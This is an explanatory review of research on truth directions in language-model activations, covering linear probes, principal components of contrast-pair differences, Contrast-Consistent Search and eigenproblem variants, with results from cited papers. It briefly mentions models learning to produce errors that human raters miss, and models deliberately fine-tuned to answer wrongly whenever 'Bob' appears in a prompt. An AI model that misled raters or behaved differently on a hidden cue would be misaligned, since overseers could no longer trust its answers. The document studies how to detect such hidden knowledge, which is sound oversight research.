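# How prominent truth is among the directions represented in pretrained language models

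## What it means for truth to be prominent inside a language model

A truth direction is a direction in a language model's internal state that separates true statements from false ones. Since about 2022, researchers have found such directions in many models, but they disagree about how prominent these directions are. The internal state also encodes a sentence's topic, grammar, tone and likely continuation, so truth may account for a large or tiny part of it. A feature's prominence, which many papers call salience, is how much of the internal state it accounts for. Prominence matters most for methods that look for truth without labels, since these tend to return the most prominent feature.

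### Activations, layers and directions

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. A pretrained model has learned only this prediction task. Versions with "Instruct" or "chat" in their names have been trained further to act as assistants. Almost all current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that keep a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe this vector as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding vector, and each layer computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to it. The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation.

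Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the main model in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026), has 32 layers and produces an activation of 4,096 numbers for each token at each layer. A ten-token sentence therefore yields 320 activations, and a researcher has to choose among them. Most choose the final token, usually the full stop, because information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last position has access to the whole sentence. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) found that true and false statements separated cleanly at the full stop in LLaMA-2 models. At the last word, one token earlier, the largest variation sometimes came from the word itself. Statements ending in "China", for example, clustered together whether they were true or not.

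An activation of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A direction in that space is a fixed set of 4,096 weights, and a point's position along the direction is the weighted sum of its numbers. Researchers look for features in directions, more than in single numbers, partly because the individual axes of the residual stream have no special status. As Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that act on it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an activation as lying more or less far along thousands of directions at once, many of which correspond to properties that help with prediction.

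The idea that models represent features as directions is a hypothesis, and its strong form, that every feature is a direction, is false. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) list several exceptions, such as the days of the week, which lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They argue that a claim about a linear feature is definite only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The definition can matter a lot. In one of their examples, a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black discs from white with 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, but distinguished "my" discs from "yours" with 99 per cent accuracy.

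### A small example

Suppose, for illustration, that a model's activations held only two numbers and came out as follows.

| Statement | Truth | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Paris is in France. | true | 3 | 1 |
| The city of Paris is in Japan. | false | 3 | −1 |
| The city of Tokyo is in Japan. | true | −3 | 1 |
| The city of Tokyo is in France. | false | −3 | −1 |

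The first number in each activation depends on the city, and the second depends on whether the statement is true. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation and compares it with a threshold. Trained on the labels, the probe would learn weights of 0 and 1, which classify all four statements correctly. Poulis and colleagues use a version that subtracts the average activation, takes the weighted sum and converts it into a probability. Its vector of weights is the truth direction. A mass-mean probe needs no training. Its direction runs from the average activation of the false statements, here (0, −1), to the average activation of the true ones, (0, 1).

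The usual score for a probe is AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one, with ties counting half. Weights of 0 and 1 give an AUROC of 1. Weights of 1 and 0, which make the score depend only on the city, give 0.5, which is chance. Weights of 0 and −1 give 0, because the probe separates the statements perfectly but scores every false statement above every true one.

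Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most (PC1), then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance (PC2), and so on. In the example, the variance is 9 along the first number and 1 along the second, so the city is PC1, with 90 per cent of the total variance, and truth is PC2, with 10 per cent. Anyone who looked only at PC1 would miss truth entirely. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace PCA on the hidden states of language networks back to Jeffrey Elman's work of 1991, and date the boom in probing to 2016–2019.

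A contrast pair is two nearly identical texts, one true and one false. The two Paris statements form one pair and the two Tokyo statements another. Subtracting the "Japan" version from the "France" version gives (0, 2) for Paris and (0, −2) for Tokyo. This cancels out the city, so truth is now PC1 and accounts for all of the variance. Before taking these differences, researchers subtract the average of all "France" versions from each "France" version, and do the same for "Japan", to remove the constant effect of the ending (in the example both averages are already zero). The sign of the difference then separates pairs whose "France" version is true from pairs whose "Japan" version is true, but does not by itself show which sign belongs to which group.

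### What counts as truth

Marks and Tegmark limit truth to factuality, meaning the truth or falsehood of a declarative statement such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam." They exclude correct question answering, honesty and compliance with instructions. "What country is Paris in? France" gives a correct answer but has no truth value on their definition. A person who says "I like that plan" without meaning it is being deceptive, but not about a fact about the world. A model that is told to answer incorrectly and places Paris in Egypt has followed its instructions but produced a false statement.

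The narrow definition still doesn't separate truth from some related notions. Marks and Tegmark chose simple, uncontroversial statements that their models were very likely to get right, and they say that they cannot use such statements to distinguish "true" from "widely believed" or "believed by educated people". Their datasets do make it possible to distinguish truth from likelihood, because in some of them the more probable statement is usually the false one.

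Other researchers differ on what counts as truth. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, include any question with exactly one right answer out of two, even whether a review is positive or negative. Poulis and colleagues add arithmetic. Some researchers study a different question, which is whether a model's own output is correct rather than whether a statement in its input is true.

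The same few datasets recur throughout this literature. Marks and Tegmark built the first five in the table below, and Burns and colleagues adapted the other three from existing collections.

| Dataset | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| cities | a city and a country | The city of Baghdad is in China. (false) |
| neg_cities | the same, with "not" | The city of Baghdad is not in China. (true) |
| sp_en_trans | a Spanish word and an English meaning | The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'. (false) |
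| larger_than | two numbers compared | Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. (true) |
| smaller_than | the reverse comparison | Eighty-one is smaller than fifty-four. (false) |
| Amazon | a product review and a proposed sentiment | "The zip broke in a week." Sentiment: positive. (false; invented example) |
| IMDB | a film review and a proposed sentiment | "I loved this movie." Sentiment: positive. (true) |
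| COPA | a premise and a proposed cause or effect | "The pavement was wet." Likelier cause: it had rained. (true; invented example) |

Marks and Tegmark gave each of their datasets a single template and topic, so that little varies apart from truth. They restricted the number comparisons to values between fifty-one and ninety-nine because, with a wider range, the size of the numbers dominated the top principal components. Fewer other features vary in these datasets than in ordinary text, so a high rank for truth on them is weaker evidence that truth is prominent. The review sets confound truth with sentiment, because "positive" is the true answer exactly when the review is favourable.

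### Five measures of prominence

The simplest measure of prominence is rank, meaning which principal component of the activations, or of the pair differences, separates true from false statements. Rank depends on what else varies in the dataset, so the same truth direction can rank first in a dataset with a single topic and far lower in one that mixes topics.

Variance share is the fraction of the total variance that lies along the truth direction. A direction that ranks first may hold half of the variance, or only a few per cent if the rest is spread thinly over thousands of directions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) uses a stricter measure that counts only the variance that the feature's value predicts, which is the R² of a linear regression from the labels to the activations. This measure excludes variation along the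 truth direction that has nothing to do with truth. A reported share also depends on which variance is used as the denominator. Poulis and colleagues report that, at the final token of layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two directions each explain about 33 per cent of the truth-related variance, which may itself be a small part of the total.

Separability is how well a probe trained with labels can separate true statements from false ones. It differs from variance because it ignores scale. If the second number in the toy example is multiplied by a hundredth, the AUROC stays at 1 but the variance share almost vanishes. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a similar gap in a small network trained to classify its inputs by two features, an easy linear one and a hard nonlinear one. The network classified new inputs perfectly on both, but in the layer just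 before the output, the easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance and the hard one about 5 per cent. That network was not a language model, so the result shows that such a gap is possible but does not settle how truth behaves in language models. Burns and colleagues had already given a general reason for caution, which is that one can stretch or shrink a direction without changing what the model does, by rescaling the later layers to match. Separability also depends on how much freedom the probe has. In small language models, *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found that the gap between a full linear probe and a single truth axis widened as the fraction of facts the model could not produce increased.

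A fourth measure is the number of examples needed to find the direction. Burns and colleagues tried their label-free method with one contrast pair, then two, four and more, and took success with few pairs as a sign of salience. This measure can mislead because the direction found with the fewest examples may only happen to correlate with truth in the sample. The number also depends on the wording of the prompt. In this test, they used the prompt that made the model's own answers most accurate for each model and dataset.

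Transfer is a probe's accuracy on a dataset other than the one it was fitted on. A probe can separate true from false statements perfectly in its original dataset and still fail on another if it has picked up something that tracks truth only in the original. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the final token, the probes were nearly perfect on these statements from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on the negated statements was close to 0.

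Strictly speaking, only rank, variance share and perhaps the number of examples measure how much a feature stands out. Separability shows that the information is present, and transfer helps show that it is about truth.

### Why prominence matters

Burns and colleagues wanted to find out what a model has learned about the world when its output is unreliable. Training on human text can teach a model common misconceptions, and training on human approval can teach it to produce errors that raters miss. When people cannot judge the answers, they cannot supply the labels needed to train a probe. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), takes yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?", attaches "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, and looks for a direction that gives the two copies opposite and confident scores. They hoped that few features besides truth would fit that description.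 They also tried a simpler top-component method, which sorts the pairs by the first principal component of their differences.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the CCS objective perfectly. The proof does not show that a linear probe could express every such property, but it removes the reason to expect consistency to single out truth. The result of the search then depends on which of the available features is most prominent.

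More recent experiments support this. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a set of political claims with a prompt that asked for factual correctness. Every method they compared, except ensembles of PCA probes, produced labels that matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. A method can also fail because the intended concept isn't prominent. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a label-free method on picking the better of two poems, where "better" secretly meant that the poem mentioned the sun. Nothing made that preference stand out to the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the method did no better than guessing.

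Whether label-free methods can find truth therefore depends largely on how prominent truth is. Burns and colleagues gave the first answer in 2022, concluding that truth tends to be salient because CCS often needed few pairs and the top-component method often worked. But the top-component method uses pair differences, and subtraction has already removed much of what would otherwise outrank truth, as in the Paris and Tokyo example above.

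## What the variance of pair differences measures

The top-component method relies on the assumption that pair differences vary most along the truth direction. If the model represents truth, subtraction will usually preserve it, but subtraction also preserves other features, and truth may not account for the most variance among them.

### What subtraction removes and what it keeps

Suppose that each question in a dataset has a "Yes" copy and a "No" copy, and that an activation is a sum of features, each with its own direction multiplied by a value. The label feature has value +1 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and the truth feature has value +1 if the copy is true and −1 if it is false. Subtracting one copy's activation from the other's leaves each direction multiplied by the change in that feature's value between the two copies.

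| Feature | "Yes" copy | "No" copy | Difference | After mean removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| label word | +1 | −1 | +2 in every pair | 0 |
| topic, length or tone of the question | s | s | 0 | 0 |
| truth, where "Yes" is right | +1 | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| truth, where "No" is right | −1 | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| label word times tone (tone s = ±1) | s | −s | 2s | +2 or −2 |

The table assumes that "Yes" is right for half of the questions and that the two tones are equally common. As in the Paris and Tokyo example, features that depend only on the question cancel in the difference, and subtracting the mean removes the constant effect of the label word. Features that flip within a pair remain if the direction of the flip varies from pair to pair.

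Mean removal can also delete part of the truth signal. If "Yes" is right for 70 per cent of the questions, the averages of the "Yes" and "No" copies contain some of that signal. Subtracting them turns the truth differences of 2 and −2 into 1.2 and −2.8, and their mean square falls from 4 to 3.36. If "Yes" were always right, none of the truth signal would be left. Burns and colleagues balanced the labels in their datasets, which avoids the problem but requires labels.

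The step also relies on every pair ending in the same two words. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* uses pairs such as "The Sun is a star." and "The Sun is a planet.", in which the changed word is different each time, so there is no constant difference to subtract. It therefore reads the activation at the full stop, which is the same token in both sentences. Without the full stop, the axis it found in the differences scored an average AUROC of 0.534 at the embeddings of six small models, before any layer had computed anything, because the differences contained information about which words had changed.

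The last row of the table is a problem because "label word times tone" flips within each pair, just as truth does, even though tone by itself cancels. This product is +1 when "Yes" follows a cheerful passage or "No" follows a gloomy one. It is identical to truth on film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative", but unrelated to truth on factual questions about a passage. Truth is always a product in this design (label word times right answer), or, in the words of a comment under the forum post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, "fundamentally an XOR in the contrast pair approach". An XOR, or exclusive or, is true when exactly one of two properties holds.

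In the experiments behind that post, linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could read several products that have no use to the model, including whether a text contained exactly one of the words "true" and "banana". One proposed explanation is interference. If the model computes feature A slightly differently whenever feature B is present, a probe can detect the combination from that systematic shift. Another commenter expected such combinations to be much less prominent than the features they are built from, unless the model has a use for them. If that is right, most products remain after subtraction but contribute little variance, and the dangerous ones are those that help with prediction, such as whether an answer agrees with an opinion stated earlier in the text.

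### Confidence and consistency

Any direction gives each text a score, which is the text's position along it. Let X be the score of the "Yes" copy and Y the score of the "No" copy, with each group's mean removed so that both average zero. Writing E for the average over pairs, the variance of the difference is

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms measure confidence, since they grow as scores move away from zero. The last term measures consistency, and is positive when the two copies tend to get scores of opposite sign. In a 2024 blog post, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, used the vector form of this identity to argue that the top-component method is better motivated than it looks. The method favors directions that give a statement and its negation opposite scores, even though it isn't defined in terms of logic.

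It rewards other things as well, as three invented directions show.

| Direction | Scores X and Y | Confidence | Consistency | Variance of difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shared topic | ±3, always equal | 18 | −18 | 0 |
| truth | ±1, always opposite | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| unrelated fluctuation | ±3, independent of each other | 18 | 0 | 18 |

The third direction has no consistency but still scores far higher than truth. This is because the formula adds confidence and consistency, so enough of one makes up for a lack of the other. Nearly identical texts leave limited room for independent fluctuations this large, but the formula allows them.

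Variance also weights each pair by the squared length of its difference, so a few pairs with unusually large differences could determine the direction. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* checked this by rescaling every difference to the same length. In two Qwen2.5 and two Llama-3.2 models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, each measured at its best layer and at the full-stop token, the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of 0.966 to 0.984 with the original (1 would mean the same direction). A few large differences therefore did not determine the direction in those data.

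### A rival that outranks truth

Now suppose that pair differences are ±2 along truth and ±3 along an independent rival direction. Noise adds a total variance of 7, spread over 700 dimensions at 0.01 each. The variance is 4 along truth and 9 along the rival, out of a total of 20, so the rival is PC1 with 45 per cent of the variance and truth is PC2 with 20 per cent.

A probe trained with labels would be almost perfect here, because the two groups sit at +2 and −2 along the truth direction and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The top-component method would perform at chance, because the sign of the rival is unrelated to truth. That failure would not be evidence that the model lacks information about truth.

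Real rivals are often correlated with truth. If the correlation is 0.5, the two agree in sign for 75 per cent of pairs. PC1 then tilts towards truth, with weights of about 0.42 on truth and 0.91 on the rival, and accounts for 52 per cent of the variance. Truth contributes about ±0.85 to a pair's score on PC1 and the rival about ±2.72, so the rival always determines the sign, and PC1 classifies 75 per cent of pairs correctly. PC1 is therefore a clean direction for the rival, though its accuracy could easily be mistaken for that of a noisy truth direction. PC2, with only 13 per cent of the variance, would classify nearly every pair correctly.

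### The CCS loss

CCS appears to avoid this dependence on variance, because it asks for logical behaviour directly. If its probe gives the "Yes" and "No" copies the probabilities p₊ and p₋, the loss is

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²,

averaged over all pairs. The first term is the consistency loss and the second the confidence loss. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 cost 0 + 0.01. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 are perfectly consistent but cost 0.25 for lack of confidence, and 0.9 and 0.9 cost 0.64 + 0.81. Farquhar and colleagues point out a quirk: the confidence term looks only for outputs near 0, so a probe forced to give every text the same output would do best at 0.4. They use a symmetric version that takes the minimum over p₊, p₋, 1 − p₊ and 1 − p₋.

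CCS makes a prediction by averaging p₊ and 1 − p₋ and checking whether the result exceeds 0.5. Fry, Fallows and colleagues show in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) that this amounts to checking the sign of the weighted sum of the pair difference. A trained CCS probe therefore classifies using the same pair differences as the top-component method, though it may use a different direction. They also advise against reading CCS outputs as probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, CCS outputs from the last encoder state of the model UnifiedQA looked far more confident than those from the last decoder state, but accuracy was 52.3 per cent for the encoder and 97.8 per cent for the decoder.

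Farquhar and colleagues prove that a probe for any yes-or-no property of the questions can minimize this loss. If h is the property's value, 0 or 1, the probe can output h for the "Yes" copy and 1 − h for the "No" copy. The outputs sum to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and one of them is 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. Replacing each output p with 1 − p wherever a probe's answer differs from the desired classification produces that classification without changing the symmetric loss. A probe for whether the question mentions a city can therefore achieve the same loss as one for whether the answer is yes.

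The construction outputs the label word times h. The linear probe that CCS normally uses can reproduce this on new questions only if the activations represent that product along some direction, and the theorems don't prove that they do. The restriction is weaker on the training questions, because a probe with 4,096 weights fitted to a few hundred pairs can produce almost any pattern of scores. A low CCS loss is therefore not by itself evidence that the probe has found truth.

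### Which term does the work

Burns and colleagues described the confidence loss as a way to prevent the useless solution in which every output is 0.5. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested this explanation by removing each loss term in turn. They read the activations at the answer token in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B and averaged over 30 random starting points.

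| Dataset | Full CCS | Confidence loss only | Consistency loss only |
|---|---|---|---|
| number comparisons | 100% | 100% | 66% |
| sp_en_trans | 99% | 96% | 64% |
| cities | 99% | 98% | 70% |
| Amazon | 93% | 94% | 67% |
| IMDB | 87% | 81% | 60% |

The consistency term, which gave the method its name, turned out to be nearly dispensable on these datasets. A further experiment blocked the useless solution without the confidence loss, by fixing the length of the weight vector so that it could not shrink to zero and by removing the directions in which the training data did not vary. Consistency alone still gave only 58 to 74 per cent accuracy. The confidence loss must therefore do more than block the useless solution, which was its stated purpose.

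When the length of the weight vector is fixed, a probe can push its outputs towards 0 or 1 only by pointing the vector where activations are spread out. On IMDB, probes trained with the confidence loss alone had an average cosine similarity above 0.5 with the first principal component of the activations. Probes trained with the consistency loss alone had almost no component along the leading directions. They had found directions in which activations vary little, so every score is close to zero and every output is close to 0.5. Any two outputs then sum to about 1, which makes the probes consistent only in a trivial sense.

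So CCS also searches for a direction along which the pair differences vary widely, though less directly than PCA does. This helps explain why it can find a prominent direction other than truth.

### Consistency relative to variance

Schouten and Bloem propose relative contrast consistency as a remedy. The sum X + Y should be small compared with the scores, rather than small in absolute terms. A direction with tiny scores then doesn't meet the criterion just because its sums are also tiny.

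They turn this into an eigenproblem, which has an exact solution and needs no random starting point. Solving an eigenproblem means finding the directions that a matrix only stretches or shrinks. Each direction (eigenvector) has a stretch factor (eigenvalue). In PCA, the best-known case, the matrix holds the covariances of the data and the eigenvalues are variances. The first of their two versions finds the direction in which summing the copies reduces the variance most, measuring the reduction by subtraction. The confidence terms cancel, so this maximises −2E[XY], the consistency term of the variance formula. The second version measures the reduction by division, which amounts to maximising consistency divided by confidence. That ratio is 1 for scores that are always opposite, 0 for unrelated scores and −1 for identical ones, whatever their size.

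Fry and colleagues had reached a related formula in 2023. Their loss rewards a large spread of X − Y and penalises a large spread of X + Y, with the balance set by a parameter λ between 0 and 1. The spread of X − Y equals confidence plus consistency, and the spread of X + Y equals confidence minus consistency, so the methods differ mainly in how much weight they give to confidence.

| Method | Quantity that the direction maximises |
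|---|---|
| top-component method | confidence + consistency |
| midpoint-displacement loss (Fry and colleagues) | (1 − 2λ) × confidence + consistency |
| contrastive eigenproblem, difference version | consistency |
| contrastive eigenproblem, ratio version | consistency ÷ confidence |

Suppose both features in the example with the independent rival are exactly opposite in the two copies. Consistency is then 2 for truth and 4.5 for the rival, so the difference version still ranks the rival first. The ratio version gives both a value close to 1 and barely separates them. Relative consistency filters out shared features and unrelated fluctuations, but it does not filter out a rival that takes opposite values in the two copies.

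Examining the variance of pair differences makes competing features easier to notice. If the pairs isolate one feature, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, at layer 16 and the answer token, Schouten and Bloem found this pattern on the Amazon dataset. On COPA, two eigenvalues stood out, and the first corresponded to the sentiment of the proposed answers. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, the eigenvalues were spread out, and CCS accuracy ranged from 49 to 90 per cent depending only on the random starting weights. The difference version gave 82 per cent. Where CCS was reliable, both versions matched it almost exactly, which is good evidence that they capture what CCS does.

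EleutherAI's VINC-S extends the top-component method by putting adjustable weights on confidence and consistency and adding two terms. One rewards giving paraphrases of a statement the same score. The other, for cases where some labels exist, rewards separating the average true example from the average false one. The objective is still an eigenproblem. EleutherAI tested the method on models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when the prompt contained "Bob" and to answer truthfully when it contained "Alice". It fitted probes on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested them on hard ones in Bob's. Averaged over all layers, the best settings reached an AUROC of 0.648, compared with 0.63 for the direction between the labelled averages and 0.611 for an equal mix of confidence and consistency. All of the best settings included the variance (confidence) term and left out consistency, although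 the team had suspected that variance was useless because it had no principled link to truth. The differences are small and fine-tuning had altered the models, so the result is weak support at most, but it agrees with the ablations of CCS.

### An axis without a sign

None of these methods requires labels for which member of a pair is true. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* gives the reason as a lemma. Swapping the labels within a pair turns its difference d into −d. PCA computes the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the products ddᵀ, and (−d)(−d)ᵀ equals ddᵀ, so the axis is the same however the labels are scrambled within pairs. For the same reason, determining which end of the axis is "true" takes one further bit of information.

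In principle, the model could be used to determine which side of the axis is the false one. Burns and colleagues suggest taking two statements that fall on opposite sides and joining them with "and". One of them must be false, so the combined statement is false and should fall on the false side. This works only if the axis tracks truth and the model can handle conjunctions. In their evaluations, they used a simpler method: they scored both orientations against the labels and kept the better one.

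That choice means accuracy can no longer fall below 50 per cent. On a test set of 200 questions, the size used for COPA, pure guessing scored this way would average about 53 per cent. Across five datasets and activations from UnifiedQA, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo, Fry and colleagues obtained 64 per cent with random directions, 71 with CCS, 73 with the first principal component of the differences and 87 with labelled probes. The gains from the two label-free methods, CCS and the principal component, should therefore be measured from 64 per cent.

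Writing the pairs also requires human knowledge. Someone has to know some astronomy to write "The Sun is a planet." as the false partner of "The Sun is a star." Yes-or-no pairs require less, since the writer only has to know that exactly one of the two answers is right. But they still give the method a substantial hint, that truth flips within every pair. Which of the flipping features varies most then depends on the model's own representation.

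## Where truth ranks among the principal components

After subtraction, several features could still vary most across contrast pairs, so researchers have to measure which one does. Burns and colleagues took the first measurements in 2022, as averages over many datasets. Later work examined one component at a time and found that truth is often the first component of the pair differences, but that on some datasets it drops to second or fourth when the researcher reads the activation one token later.

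### The evidence from 2022

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. The datasets covered sentiment (IMDB and Amazon), the topic of a text (AG-News and DBpedia-14), inference from one text to another (RTE and QNLI), story completion (COPA and Story-Cloze), questions about passages (BoolQ) and common sense (PIQA). They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 for COPA) and phrased each example with about nine prompts. They used 60 per cent of the examples for fitting and the rest for testing. They read the activation at the last token of the last layer.

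The comparison covered CCS, the top-component method and a bimodal search, which looks for a direction along which the pair differences form two clusters. Logistic regression trained with labels served as a ceiling. The accuracies below are percentages, averaged over datasets and prompts.

| Method | RoBERTa | DeBERTa | GPT-J | T5 | UnifiedQA | T0 | Mean without T0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
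| model's own answers, calibrated | 64.3 | 76.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 80.4 | 90.5 | 67.2 |
| CCS | 62.1 | 78.5 | 61.7 | 71.5 | 82.1 | 77.6 | 71.2 |
| top-component method | 65.7 | 77.0 | 60.8 | 68.3 | 78.8 | 65.3 | 70.1 |
| bimodal search | 63.6 | 77.9 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 70.2 |
| regression with labels | 79.8 | 86.1 | 78.1 | 84.6 | 89.8 | 90.5 | 83.7 |

The mean leaves out T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets, and even some of the test examples.

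The top-component method reaches 98 per cent of the accuracy of CCS without using any notion of logical consistency. The two methods share a decision rule and differ only in how they choose a direction, which changes accuracy by about one percentage point. This suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the contrast pairs, and that quite different searches perform similarly given these pairs. The result supports the claim that truth is salient, but only in closely matched texts, where the direction of greatest variance seems to correspond to truth fairly often.

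Burns and colleagues concluded that truth often lies in a high-variance direction of the pair differences, but one can't tell how often from an average. A mean of 70 per cent could come from a first component that is moderately accurate on every dataset, or from one that tracks truth closely on some datasets and not at all on others. Accuracy did vary for CCS, at least, which scored about 94 per cent on Amazon with DeBERTa but 78.5 per cent with that model over all ten datasets. The mean should also be compared with a baseline, since random directions scored 64 per cent in the similar test by Fry and colleagues.

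Regression with labels reached 90.5 per cent on T0, which is left out of the mean, so the right answers are easy to recover from its activations. The bimodal search reached 79.0 per cent, but the top-component method reached only 65.3. In T0, then, true and false pairs often form separate clumps along a direction other than the one of greatest variance. Leaving T0 out is fair when the comparison is with the model's own answers, but it also removes the clearest evidence against equating truth with PC1.

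Not all of the six models were purely pretrained. Burns and colleagues had fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa on an inference dataset, for example. GPT-J is the only one of the six that, like most current models, generates text token by token with a single stack of layers. The top-component method scored lowest on GPT-J, at 60.8 per cent, 17 points below its ceiling.

### What success with one pair implies

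The other argument for salience was that CCS needs few pairs. For each sample size, Burns and colleagues drew 32 random samples and averaged the results. CCS often did well with very little data, sometimes with a single pair, although results varied greatly between datasets.

One pair could suffice even if truth did not make up most of each pair difference. In the earlier invented example, pair differences are ±2 along truth, with noise of variance 0.01 in each of 700 other directions. Suppose a probe points along the difference of one pair. (CCS is not exactly this probe, but with one pair it has little else to learn from.) The probe scores another pair by multiplying the two differences in each dimension and adding up the results. Truth contributes +4 or −4 to this sum, while the noise typically contributes only about 0.26 in either direction, because the 700 small products mostly cancel.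 The probe is therefore almost always right, even though noise accounts for 64 per cent of the variance.

Adding the independent rival of ±3 changes the score by a further +9 or −9, and the probe sorts pairs by the rival. Success with one pair therefore suggests that no single rival varies as much as truth does, but it provides little evidence about truth's share of the total. The large differences between datasets would be expected if some contain a strong rival and others do not.

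### One component at a time

For nine datasets, Schouten and Bloem computed the first five principal components of the pair differences in layer 16 of Llama-2-7B and used each component on its own as a classifier. They did this at the answer token, the word that differs within a pair, and again at the full stop that follows it. In the table, ent_bank, SNLI and RTE all test whether a conclusion follows from given sentences.

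| Dataset | Answer token: PC1 | Answer token: best of PC1–PC5 | Full stop: PC1 | Full stop: best of PC1–PC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| number comparisons | 1.00 | PC1 | 0.56 | PC4 (0.94) |
| sp_en_trans | 0.98 | PC1 | 0.99 | PC1 |
| cities | 0.99 | PC1 | 0.51 | PC2 (0.97) |
| Amazon | 0.94 | PC1 | 0.53 | PC2 (0.92) |
| IMDB | 0.87 | PC1 | 0.87 | PC1 |
| ent_bank | 0.82 | PC1 | 0.86 | PC1 |
| SNLI | 0.77 | PC1 and PC3 (tied) | 0.81 | PC1 |
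| COPA | 0.54 | PC2 (0.71) | 0.49 | PC5 (0.65) |
| RTE | 0.49 | PC2 (0.68) | 0.58 | PC2 (0.66) |

PC1 is the best of the five components, or ties for best, on seven of the nine datasets at the answer token, but on only four at the full stop. On the number comparisons, cities and Amazon, PC1 falls from near-perfect accuracy at the answer token to roughly chance at the full stop, where a lower component still classifies more than 90 per cent of pairs correctly. The information about truth has barely changed, but it is now in a lower-ranked component. Someone who applied the top-component method at the full stop would wrongly conclude that this model doesn't represent where cities are.

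Schouten and Bloem suggest that PC1 in these three cases is a direction with high overall variance. The difference version of their eigenproblem, which ranks directions by consistency alone, supports this. At the full stop, it scored 93 per cent on the number comparisons, 99 on cities and 93 on Amazon. The direction that outranked truth must therefore have done so because of the confidence part of the variance. Its scores are large but do not reliably take opposite signs in the two copies. It is not known what this direction encodes.

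The difference version fails on COPA for another reason. It does no better than PC1 at the answer token (53 per cent) because the leading direction, which tracks sentiment, takes opposite values within pairs. RTE is harder to interpret. No component exceeds 0.68, and the best of 30 CCS runs reached only 61 per cent at the answer token and 68 per cent at the full stop. Truth may rank below fifth on RTE, or a model of this size may not know the answers. A labelled probe on the same activations would help to distinguish these explanations. The best-of-five figures for COPA and RTE also somewhat overstate the components' performance, since picking the best one requires labels.

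### Flat spectra and unreliable searches

The eigenvalues can be used to predict roughly, without labels, where CCS will be unreliable. Schouten and Bloem plotted the ten largest for each dataset at the answer token. In some spectra, such as Amazon's, one value was well above the rest, while others, such as SNLI's, sloped gently. The datasets with flatter spectra were the ones on which CCS was unreliable. Across 30 random starting points, the standard deviation of accuracy rounded to zero on the number comparisons, sp_en_trans, cities, Amazon and IMDB, but was between 6 and 14 percentage points on the other four datasets. This is plausibly because, when several directions satisfy the objective about equally well, the starting point determines which one the search reaches.

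These eigenvalues measure consistency, not the variance of the pair differences, so they do not give truth's share of the variance. They also come only from the answer token. At the full stop, CCS varied by no more than one percentage point across all its runs on the number comparisons, cities and Amazon, the three datasets where PC1 failed, so a reliable result there does not show that truth ranks first. A single large eigenvalue shows only that one feature dominates the contrast, and that feature need not be truth.

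### Why one token makes such a difference

At the answer token, the difference in activations between the two sentences of a pair reflects both their different answer words and how the model represents the statement's truth. Measuring the difference at the full stop avoids mixing the two, because that token is the same in both sentences.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* measured the effect of a final full stop by building the same pairs with and without one in six small models. It compared the leading direction of the pair differences with a full linear probe. The probe's AUROC was higher by an average of 0.094 with the full stop and 0.016 without it, and in one model the advantage disappeared without the full stop. Read at the answer word, truth would therefore appear to fit on a single direction in nearly every model. The paper attributes this to the answer word itself, but the evidence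 is indirect. Word identity alone barely beat chance at the embeddings, and models may also represent a word's fit most clearly at that word. The choice of token does change the direction that the method finds, since the axes fitted with and without the full stop had a cosine similarity of 0.474, or an angle of about 62 degrees.

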